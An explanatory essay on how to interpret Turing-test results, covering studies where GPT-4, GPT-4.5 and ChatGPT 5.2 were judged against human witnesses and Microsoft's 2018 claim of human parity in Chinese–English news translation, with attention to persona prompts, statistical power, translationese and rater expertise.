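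When there is only one witness, a generous interrogator can call everyone human, which helps a machine with a few convincing habits. In a three-party test, the interrogator must choose between the machine and a person, so this generosity doesn't help the machine. But a trick can still win if the human witness doesn't use it. For example, if interrogators treat slang as a sign of humanity and the human witness happens to write in plain sentences, using slang may be enough for the machine to be judged human.

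A machine would score 50% if it were evenly matched with every human witness, but also if it always beat a careless half of them and always lost to the other half. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the machine matched the people who were trying.

Jones and Bergen mention an experiment that would help settle the question. They write that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses would show how much of the 73% came from the role and how much from the model's skill in playing it. It would also make the human group more conforming, like the scripted group in the first section, which might make the machine harder to detect even if people played the role well.

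### More human than the humans

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than guessing would explain, so they did see a difference between it and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the person in 73% of those games, so GPT-4.5 was not strictly indistinguishable from these people. LLaMa came closer to being indistinguishable in its 15-minute games, where interrogators chose it 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

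Jones and Bergen answer this objection by pointing out that people also differ from one another. If two people competed as witnesses, one might well have a more convincing manner and win most of the time, but nobody would call the winner less human. A machine might be better than most people at seeming human, just as it might be better than most at writing code.

That is a reasonable answer if the persona counts as one unusually convincing individual. But the study can't show how convincing such individuals are, because no round compared two human witnesses, and each person was a witness only four times in the five-minute games, too few to measure individual ability. A few rounds with two human witnesses would have shown how much win rates vary among ordinary people. If the best tenth of the students won 73% of those rounds, GPT-4.5's score would look like that of an unusually convincing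 student. The persona would look more like an exaggerated idea of a person if no student won much more than 55%.

The researchers' explanation is that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. On this view, the people who lost to GPT-4.5 did not necessarily behave like machines. Interrogators chose the human in 77% of games against ELIZA and 27% against GPT-4.5, although the human witnesses came from the same pool. Each of GPT-4.5's wins is an instance of the confederate effect, in which a person is mistaken for a machine, but the same person might have easily beaten ELIZA with the same replies.

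### Two-party tests and the pass mark

In a *two-party* test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Earlier experiments with language models usually took this form, and the largest was an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in a month, in two-minute chats. Players recognised machines 60% of the time and people 73% of the time.

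The human players were an awkward comparison group because many of them pretended to be bots. When two humans chatted, each was trying to guess what the other was, and both could choose their own aims. The designers had hidden each player's guess from their partner, fearing that showing it would encourage this pretence. Afterwards they considered a ranking that would penalise players whose partners mistook them for bots. Players who successfully imitated bots lowered the recognition rate for humans, though nobody knows by how much.

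In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen separated the roles of interrogator and witness, and told human witnesses to convince the interrogator that they were human. Volunteers found the game through social media and played for up to five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt and 6% with its worst, and they correctly identified real people in 66%. With a prompt borrowed from *Human or Not?*, the success rate was 21%, about half the average for the bots in the original game. That prompt was used in only 43 games, so the comparison is rough, but it hints that a machine's score can depend heavily on the setting.

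The 2024 study used 500 Prolific workers, each of whom played once, in one role. Interrogators called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen attribute the low figure for people to changing expectations. People are easy to recognise when machines are poor, but as people come to think more highly of AI, they should more often mistake one another for it. If so, the human baseline can fall even if people write as they did before.

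Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the standard. Some commentators have used a pass rate of 30%, taken from Turing's prediction, but Jones and Bergen find that figure arbitrary. They prefer 50%, because interrogators are then no better than chance at identifying the machine. GPT-4 met that standard but fell significantly short of the human witnesses. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), by the same group, describes GPT-4's 54% as no different from chance but "still short of the human threshold (67%)".

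| Test | Machine taken for human | People taken for human |
|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, all bots | 40% | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen 2023, GPT-4 with its best prompt | 50% | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen 2024, GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o with a persona, transcripts only | 84% | 73% |

All four clear 30%, three reach 50%, and only GPT-4o matches the people.

For a claim of indistinguishability, the rate at which interrogators judge real people to be human seems a better standard than 50%. If interrogators are suspicious and call only 40% of real people human, a machine that behaved exactly like a person would also score 40% and fail at a 50% mark. Interrogators in the 2024 study were more trusting, so GPT-4 could pass at 50% even though they could still tell it from a person to some extent. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4 witnesses, they would have been right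 in 56.5% of games, the average of their accuracy with people (67%) and with GPT-4 (46%). They may have been trusting because they misjudged the odds of meeting a machine. Three-quarters of them were talking to one, but about 48% of all verdicts were "human", as if they had expected roughly equal numbers of people and machines.

One advantage of the 50% mark is that, in a two-party test, it doesn't depend on how hard the human witnesses try. A standard based on the human rate becomes easier to meet when the witnesses are careless or, as in *Human or Not?*, pretend to be bots. In 2024, Jones and Bergen justified the two-party format partly by saying that it removes "the confound of the third player's humanlikeness". Two years later they preferred the three-party format, because it lets the interrogator compare the machine with a real person and makes clear that exactly one witness is human.

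In a three-party test, the machine's and the human's win rates add up to 100%, so a machine that scores 50% has also matched the people it played against. Evaluators therefore don't have to choose between 50% and the human win rate as the pass mark. An interrogator who is too trusting or too suspicious no longer distorts the result, but human witnesses who make little effort now directly raise the machine's score.

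## Turing tests among people who share a culture or know each other

In Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, language models did worse among students at one university than among online workers, possibly because the students had more in common. For about twenty years, sociologists have used the same format to study what members of a group have in common. In a *sociological imitation game*, an interrogator who belongs to a group types questions to two hidden people, a fellow member and an outsider posing as one. In an example from Segersven and Mannila's *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Scots try to tell fellow Scots from English people pretending to be Scottish.

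### Passing as a member of a group

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use these games to study *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk like the members of a group without being able to do what they do. Collins acquired some himself during years spent among gravitational-wave physicists, and found himself arguing with them about noise in their detectors (Collins and Evans, 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*).

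Their boldest conjecture is that someone who has learned only how a group talks can in principle pass any test conducted in language alone. In 2007 they ran imitation games involving blind people to find where the conjecture failed, and were surprised not to find the limit. Their earlier article, *Quantifying the Tacit*, also covers games with colour-blind people, people with perfect pitch, and men and women. Collins did not expect computers to pass such tests, because he thought they could not be socialised. Language models are an awkward case for this view because they have learned from an enormous amount of people's talk without belonging to any of their groups.

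Whether an outsider passes also depends on the group. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) explain in *Cultural Competence in Context* that interrogators succeed when their ability to tell members from non-members exceeds the outsider's fluency. That ability is greatest in an active group whose members share a way of talking. In earlier Finnish games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

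### The Finnish test

In May 2026 Segersven and Henttonen ran the game in Finnish, with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 as the outsider. They had registered a prediction that interrogators would beat chance, because language models learn from far less Finnish than English, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard, and many Finns use AI and might recognise its style.

Thirty-six people from Tampere University's participant database completed the game. Each was both interrogator and witness, questioning one participant while answering another. For every question, the interrogator saw the human's and the model's answers together, chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers raffled four €50 gift cards among the participants and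 mention no reward for being convincing.

The usual measure in these games is the *identification ratio* (IR):

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided, even if it was right. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance. When nobody is undecided, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75% gives a ratio of 0.5. Undecided verdicts move the ratio towards 0, so an imitator can look better simply because interrogators are cautious.

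The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. Segersven and Henttonen had decided that the model would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from 0, and it passed.

This standard is easy to meet with 36 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, or an accuracy of 35% to 68% if nobody is undecided. The result also can't show whether Finnish made the task harder for the model, because GPT-5's 59% win rate in Jones and Bergen's longer games equals a ratio of about −0.18, which is well inside the Finnish interval.

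The researchers also instructed the model to make each answer about as long as the human's. Without such an instruction, length can be an obvious difference. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people into group chats with several smaller language models. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's. The human judges were 72% accurate, but length was probably not the main reason, since they were about as accurate with the less wordy models.

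Matching the length of ChatGPT's replies to the witness's removes a clue that has little to do with being Finnish, but it also lets the human determine how much ChatGPT has to write. If a witness replied in four words, ChatGPT had to write only about four, which left little text that could reveal it as a machine. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the instruction to match length may have helped the model and suggest running the test with and without it.

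### Why colloquial Finnish misled the interrogators

The interrogators did worst when they judged by language. In 58 of the 178 question rounds they relied mainly on wording, grammar, typing errors and the like, and the ratio for those rounds was −0.35. In the other 120 rounds it was about 0.13. These figures are rough, because the two researchers sorted the rounds by hand and at first disagreed about 39% of them. In 23 rounds, an interrogator mentioned *puhekieli*, or colloquial Finnish, as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

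In most of those rounds, the colloquial answer had come from the model. The researchers had described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable prompt. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses everyday expressions and sometimes leaves sentences incomplete. The human witnesses had only minimal instructions, and the people who signed up for the study were 37 on average. Some witnesses evidently wrote tidier Finnish than the model.

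In one round, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer was chatty, and the other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator judged the chatty answer to be the human's, citing its missing comma and the colloquial verb form *mee*. Segersven and Henttonen present this as an example of how the strategy misled people, so the Bitcoin answer apparently came from the human.

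In imitation games with human outsiders, language has consistently been the most reliable cue, because outsiders make mistakes in the local style. It was unreliable here because ChatGPT could write colloquial Finnish and the interrogators didn't expect it to. They presumably knew Finnish well enough but had an outdated idea of what AI could do.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes an extreme form of this problem, in which the interrogators and the human witnesses do not share a language. A machine that fits the interrogators' idea of a normal person will seem more normal to them than the witnesses do. Like GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, it will win too often to count as indistinguishable from the witnesses. The Finns shared a language, but some interrogators still expected a more casual style than the witnesses used.

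### Rock climbers

A pilot study among rock climbers had a different result. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed as a climber on several subjects but failed on bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila add that its jargon and factual knowledge were convincing, but its talk of fear and training discipline was not.

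Asking about the body was less useful in the Finnish test than in the climbing test. Interrogators looked for signs of a body or physical surroundings in 14 rounds, a very small sample, and the ratio for those rounds was 0. A plausible explanation is that climbers have all been frightened on a rock face, so the witness has something to say about it and the interrogator can tell when an answer sounds wrong. Finns may not have a bodily experience that is as specific and as widely shared. But the Finnish test also used a newer model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the group. Repeating the climbing test with ChatGPT 5.2 would help separate the effect of the group from that of the model.

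Collins and Evans's conjecture implies that a person who had never climbed could learn to talk convincingly about fear on a rock face by spending enough time with climbers. If they are right, ChatGPT-4 failed because it had not fully learned how climbers talk, and a later model might succeed without having a body.

### Imitating one particular person

A harder test for a machine is to pass as a named person whom the judges know. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several imitations of one volunteer from ten years of private messages, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Some versions looked up relevant old messages or stored memories before answering. Others learned the volunteer's style through further training on the messages, and some combined the two methods.

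The test used 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about personal opinions. For each question, judges saw the volunteer's own answer mixed in with the imitations and ranked all the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

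The friends ranked the real person's answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers did not, and they significantly preferred one imitation to the real person. That imitation looked up memories but was not trained in the volunteer's style. Imitations that only looked things up did worst among the friends.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, for the people and the exposure to new things. The strangers' favourite imitation expressed a leaning towards big cities but also an occasional wish for the quiet of a small town. It came last among the imitations in the rankings that Guo and colleagues print for this question. A friend may know that the volunteer doesn't talk in such a balanced way, but a stranger has no reason to find the answer suspicious.

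Both panels judged the same volunteer, so the difference in results must come from the judges. This was not clear in Jones and Bergen's comparison of students with online workers. The difference between friends and strangers is good evidence that knowing a person helps, but the study had only seven friends, five strangers and one volunteer. Its very small p-values probably exaggerate the certainty, because they are based on many rankings by the same few people.

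### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation in live chat, unlike Guo and colleagues' study, whose judges could not ask follow-up questions. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator spends up to ten minutes in a chat room with a friend (the target) and an impersonator pretending to be that friend. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper.

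The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, such as what the interrogator gave the target for their last birthday, because a single answer could end the game. This improves the conversation but stops interrogators from using much of what friends know about each other. The first Loebner contest's ban on trickery similarly ruled out the judges' most useful questions.

The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends and no AI. If the interrogator was right, the interrogator and the target received $5 each. If not, the impersonator received $10. Interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. Closeness seemed to help both sides. Interrogators in the closest group were wrong in all three rounds, while those in the two next closest groups were right in all of theirs.

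These all-human rounds, which Jones and Bergen's experiment lacked, show that a human impostor can also be hard to detect under these rules. If the researchers had tested only an AI impersonator and interrogators had done no better than chance, readers could have mistakenly attributed the result entirely to the AI's ability.

The AI system imitated the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, and drew on 434,085 messages the author had sent or received, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without being told that one player was an AI. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place and a friend impersonated him. In another twenty rounds, the author played against the system.

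| Rounds | Result | 95% confidence interval | Result needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends only: interrogator finds the target | 17 of 30 | 39–73% | 21 of 30 |
| System against a friend: interrogator picks the system | 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 9 of 10 |
| Author against the system: interrogator picks the author | 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 15 of 20 |

None of the results differs significantly from an even split, so Wellyanto and colleagues only hypothesize that the system imitated the author better than his friends did, but not perfectly. Even if the system truly beat the friends 70% of the time, ten rounds would give a significant result only about 15% of the time. The researchers would need roughly 50 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size, and roughly 85 for the same chance of detecting the author's apparent advantage of 65%.

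The test had two other problems that more rounds would not fix. The friends had already read the system's messages before the rounds that compared it with the author. The author also had to handle two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each of its chats.

The friends may have tried less hard, too. In the rounds with the AI, each received $10 whatever the outcome, and human impersonators sent an average of 10.3 messages per round. In the friends-only study, where only winners were paid, they sent 19.6. But the system's reply delay of about 25 seconds may also have slowed everyone down, as interrogators wrote less in the AI study too. If the impersonators did try less hard, the system's 7 wins out of 10 overstate how well it would do against friends who were trying.

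The friends' comments are informative even though the scores are not. Several thought the system overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis or saying his "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. One friend who correctly picked the author had noticed a mention of New Orleans, where they had been on a bachelor party together. Some of their shared history therefore came up despite the ban on personal questions.

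### Differences that judges miss

Judges can fail to identify a machine because its text is just like people's, or because they miss or misread the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separately measured *encoding*, the information in a text about who wrote it, and *readout*, how well a judge extracts that information.

People and GPT-5 read short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and answered a written question about what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only correct answers and made 120 pairs, each with one human answer and one from GPT-5. They asked 1,920 people to judge one pair each. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's.

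To measure encoding, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. It correctly distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5% of the time. GPT-5's answers had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. In a parallel experiment with the older GPT-4, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, so GPT-5 wrote more like people but was still easy to distinguish from them.

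To measure readout, they used *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates a judge's skill from a habit of favouring, say, whichever answer comes first. Suppose the task is to find the human's answer. Saying "first" when the human's answer is first is a hit, and saying "first" when it is second is a false alarm. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A judge who guesses has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so d′ is 0. A judge with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

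When GPT-5 wrote the AI answers, people had a d′ of 0.27 when looking for the human's answer and 0.77 when looking for the AI's. For judges who don't favour either position, that is roughly 55% and 65% correct. Both results are better than chance but far below the classifier's. GPT-5 was a much better judge than people, with a d′ of about 2 in both tasks.

The difference between the two human scores is odd, since choosing one answer as the AI's means choosing the other as the human's. Researchers running Turing tests usually ask judges to find the human, which was the harder task here. The same judges might therefore have looked more skilled if asked to find the machine.

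Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were using an outdated cue. GPT-4's answers had been noticeably longer than people's, and judges had relied on length with some success. GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's, but judges still gave length substantial weight. Frequent chatbot users were better at finding the AI's answer and made better use of punctuation and typing errors. The continued reliance on length resembles the Finnish result, in which interrogators trusted colloquial language after it had stopped being a sign of a human.

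The 92.5% figure might not apply to a Turing test. GPT-5 was explaining stories and had not been told to sound human. A persona prompt might have made it add typing errors and use less punctuation. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, whereas each person judged one pair and had no chance to learn. The classifier's accuracy also depended partly on the comparison group's habits, and it would have lost one of its best clues if the human writers had proofread their answers.

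### What a pass shows about the human group

In the Finnish test, interrogators cited colloquial language in 23 rounds. They reached a verdict in 17 of these, and 15 of those verdicts were wrong. The language of the answers did contain a clue to who had written them, but the interrogators drew the wrong conclusion from it. An overall ratio near 0 is therefore not evidence that the Finnish witnesses wrote like ChatGPT. In Guo and colleagues' study, strangers also missed differences that the volunteer's friends noticed.

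When a machine passes, it shows that these judges could not reliably use whatever differences existed between the machine and these people to tell them apart. The people may still vary widely among themselves, and a simple classifier may still be able to separate their writing from the machine's. The group may also still have a culture of its own. In the earlier games, Finnish Somalis struggled to imitate majority Finns, which shows that majority Finns had something recognisable in common.

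Evaluators could learn more by having the same interrogators test human outsiders and a machine in the same game. If the outsiders failed and the machine passed, that would show that the group has recognisable habits, and that the machine had either learned them or benefited from interrogators looking for human mistakes. If both passed, the group's members might have little in common that shows up in text, or might not know which questions would reveal it.

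## Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in Chinese–English translation

In a translation evaluation, translators supply the human baseline and raters judge the translations, usually without knowing which came from a machine. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that raters had found no significant difference in quality between their system's English translations of Chinese news and those of professional translators. Over the next two years, other researchers had the same translations rated again, and raters judged the human ones better. Most of these experiments kept the same human translations but changed the raters, how much of each article they saw, and which sentences they rated.

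### What Microsoft measured

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) said a machine achieves parity if "there is no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give its translations of a test set and the scores they give human translations of the same text. They noted that a system could meet this definition and still make mistakes. They also said their result applied to the test sentences and human translations they used, and would not necessarily carry over to other languages or subjects.

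The 2,001 Chinese sentences came from the 2017 news test of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest for translation systems. A translation company supplied the human translations used as the baseline, and its translators were told to translate from scratch, without online translation engines.

Each round used 15 raters, all bilingual crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters, then compared them with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. Microsoft counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more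 than 5% of the time.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Combo-6, Microsoft's top-scoring system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch (the baseline) | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

Combo-6 and the baseline were statistically tied, and both scored significantly higher than everything below them in the table. This result depended heavily on the choice of translators. Combo-6 beat WMT's own published human translation of the test set by almost seven points. Microsoft could have used that translation as its baseline and claimed to have surpassed people, but it doubted the translation's quality and paid for a better one.

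Microsoft's developers also could not see the human translations while building the system. The researchers planted damaged translations to catch inattentive raters, repeated the experiment on different sentences and released all the ratings. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, praised the release and agreed that Microsoft had followed the field's best practices. They were criticizing the accepted evaluation method, and wrote that the different result of their own experiment "does not imply an error on either our or their part".

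### Why a tie does not show equality

Suppose raters score a human translation 1 point higher on average than a machine's, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to 4. The gap is not significant, so the machine has reached parity by Microsoft's definition, but the human translation could still be 4 points better. To show that the two are about equal, researchers would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say 1 point either way, and have enough ratings for the whole interval to fit inside that range.

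As in the Finnish Turing test, an experiment with less *statistical power* is more likely to produce a pass. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) defines power roughly as the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Power falls when there are fewer sentences or raters are less consistent.

Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings for each system, but *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found that these covered only 181 different sentences, with about nine ratings each once the quality checks were removed. Extra ratings of a sentence give a better estimate of how good that translation is, but not of how well the system would translate other sentences. Counting repeated ratings as separate evidence therefore made the tie look better supported than it was. It did not cause the tie, because it usually makes a difference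 easier to find.

Microsoft also ran the experiment on three other sets of sentences. The human baseline scored higher than Combo-6 on all three, by between 0.7 and about 2 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, so each counted as parity. If the two were equally good, the human baseline would lead on all three sets about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of a difference, but it hardly supports equality.

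### Chinese sentences that began as English

About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. WMT's organisers had taken roughly 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,000 from English news, and had each set translated into the other language. This gave them a test for both directions at half the cost, but it meant that Microsoft's system was translating about half of the sentences back into their original language.

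Researchers call the distinctive language of translated text *translationese*. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) explains that translations tend to be simpler, more standardized and more explicit than original writing, and that they keep some features of the source language. Simpler sentences are easier for a machine to translate. Traces of English in the translated Chinese probably also help, because the machine has less to rearrange.

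In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) checked whether the translated Chinese was simpler. They counted the different words in samples of equal length and found that the original Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary.

Graham and colleagues split Microsoft's main results according to the language in which each sentence was first written:

| Source sentences | Number | Human baseline | Combo-6 |
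|---|---|---|---|
| Originally Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Originally English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| All | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The overall tie came from averaging two opposite results. The human translation led by 2.8 points on text originally written in Chinese, and the machine led by 3.8 points on text that was already a translation. The machine scored 9.5 points higher on the already translated text than on the original Chinese, while the human translation scored only 2.9 points higher.

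The two halves contain different sentences, so some of the rise could come from easier topics. But Zhang and Toral compared original and translated sentences in 17 translation directions at WMT between 2016 and 2018, and the best system scored lower on the original text in every one. The difference ranged from very large for English into Latvian in 2017 to almost none for Russian into English in 2018.

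Toral and colleagues reanalyzed Microsoft's existing translations and ratings, pooling all the rounds and adjusting for sentence length and differences between raters. When they included only the half of the test originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than the machine translation.

The researchers also asked five raters to rank the human baseline, Combo-6 and Google Translate on 503 sentences, which they read in their original order with the neighbouring Chinese sentences visible. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which gives a translation a higher score the more often raters prefer it. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Combo-6 scored 1.20, a significant difference. On those originally written in English, Combo-6 scored 1.06 and the human translation scored 0.77, but the difference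 was not significant.

The human translation also did significantly better across all 503 sentences. One reason may be that nearly 60% of these sentences were originally Chinese, compared with about half in Microsoft's experiment. Another may be that the raters could see some context, but all of them could, so this experiment can't show how much it mattered.

Mixing original and translated source sentences had been less of a problem when WMT only ranked machines. Graham and colleagues found that translated source text raised most systems' scores by similar amounts, so the gaps between systems changed little. Human translators' scores don't rise in the same way, so including translated text can make a test unfair to them even if it compares machines fairly.

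### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk used only articles originally written in Chinese and varied how much of each article the raters saw. They recruited professional translators with at least three years' experience from ProZ, an online marketplace for freelancers. The raters chose between the human baseline and Combo-6, or called a tie. Four of them saw the Chinese and judged accuracy (*adequacy*). Four native English speakers saw only the English and judged fluency.

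| Question | What raters saw | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When the professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they chose the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, which is not a significant difference. With whole articles, they chose the machine translation 74 times and the human one 104 times, a significant difference. Among comparisons where they chose one over the other, the machine's share fell from 54% for sentences to 42% for articles. That drop is about 2.5 standard errors if all the ratings are treated as independent, but they were not fully independent because two raters judged each text.

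The single-sentence accuracy figures come from only two of the four raters, because the researchers excluded the two who had already read some of the sentences in full articles. Including them would give 179 choices for the machine translation and 184 for the human one, still close to even. The two remaining raters also shifted towards the human translation when they judged articles, choosing it 49 times and the machine translation 36 times, so using different raters did not cause the change.

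Raters who see only one sentence at a time can miss translation errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the first two sentences of a news report about a festival in Hong Kong. Microsoft's system translated the same Chinese name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. The human translator wrote "Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. A rater who reads only the second sentence of the machine translation may find a python festival odd but has no proof of a mistake, while one who reads both sentences can see that the event has two names and that at least one is wrong. A rater who also has the Chinese text has a better chance of catching the error from the second sentence alone, but would have to check the name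 closely.

Combo-6 made this kind of mistake because it translated each sentence separately. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but Combo-6 used three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Microsoft showed evaluators one sentence at a time, which removed an advantage of the human translators, who could keep the whole article in mind.

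The fluency results were less expected, because fluency was supposed to be this type of system's strength. Raters preferred the human English even when judging single sentences, by 106 choices to 66. Microsoft had asked its raters only about accuracy, so its parity claim might well have failed if it had also asked which version was better English. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suggest that the accuracy raters, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been more comfortable with the machine's literal wording.

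### Professional and non-professional raters

Two of Toral and colleagues' five raters were professional translators. The other three were language-technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers with advanced English but had no translation qualifications. Läubli and colleagues' 2020 paper reports the same ratings, so the two papers are not independent evidence about rater expertise.

On original Chinese text, the professionals' ratings gave the human translation a TrueSkill score of 2.25 and Combo-6 a score of 1.20, a significant difference. The researchers also rated the human translation higher, by 1.32 to 0.94, but the difference was not significant, so their ratings alone would meet Microsoft's definition of parity. Agreement between raters was low in both groups, but lower among the researchers (0.13) than among the professionals (0.25), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement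 and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is fairly weak evidence that expertise matters. There were only five raters. One of the professionals was a native English speaker and none of the researchers was, so first language could explain some of the difference. Neither paper tests whether the gap between the two groups was larger than chance would produce. Using professional raters was also not enough on its own to overturn the parity result, because Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's professionals found no significant difference in accuracy between the human and machine translations when they saw single sentences.

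Expert raters did not always prefer the human translations either. One test passage announced a talk about the history of Los Angeles's Central Library. The human version misspelled the city as "Los Angles" and left out the words for "downtown" and "history", while Microsoft's version was smoother but put the event in the past. Both professionals ranked Microsoft's version higher. Two of the researchers called it a tie, and the third ranked the human version last, below Google's. Toral and colleagues take this as a sign that non-experts are too tolerant of machine errors, but it seems to suggest at least as strongly that the two researchers who called it a tie were too tolerant of human errors.

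### Two professional translations of the same articles

The experiments on raters kept the human baseline fixed. In 2020, Läubli and colleagues changed it by ordering a second translation of the original Chinese articles from a different company, whose service included a check by a native English speaker. Professional translators again acted as raters. These were their choices for accuracy when they read whole articles:

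| Comparison | Chose first | Tie | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's baseline against Combo-6 | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Second translation against Combo-6 | 50.0% | 9.0% | 41.0% |
| Microsoft's baseline against second translation | 64.0% | 9.0% | 27.0% |

All of these results except the second were significant, so by Microsoft's definition, Combo-6 was at parity with one professional translation but not the other. However, the first two rows are so similar that the difference in significance means little. The third row is more informative, because raters distinguished the two human translations from each other more clearly than they distinguished either one from Combo-6.

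On single sentences, raters chose the second translation 46.6% of the time and Combo-6 34.6%. The researchers call this difference not significant, but a simple test on the 416 ratings they report gives a p-value below 0.01. Their conclusion that the second translation was indistinguishable from Combo-6 in accuracy is therefore better supported for articles than for sentences.

The second translation seems to have lost accuracy through heavy editing for style. A bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences in each version without knowing which version was which. The second translation left out some of the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 for Microsoft's baseline and 34 for Combo-6. It once dropped the word "recently" from a report of meetings between the Chinese company Suning and Apple. However, raters who read whole articles preferred the second translation's fluency to the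 machine's by 61% to 18%.

The same check found at least one error in 81 of the baseline's 150 sentences, 103 of the second translation's and 118 of Combo-6's. These totals depend heavily on how strict the checker was. Microsoft had examined 500 of Combo-6's sentences and found incorrect words in 7.6%, while this checker found them in 57%. Any difference in difficulty between the two samples could hardly explain so large a gap.

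Toral and colleagues had already doubted the quality of Microsoft's baseline. They suspected that it was the work of inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output. This is speculation, and Microsoft says it found negligible overlap with the output of online engines. But Toral and colleagues had found many errors in the half of the test that was originally in English, where the translators had to work from poor Chinese translations.

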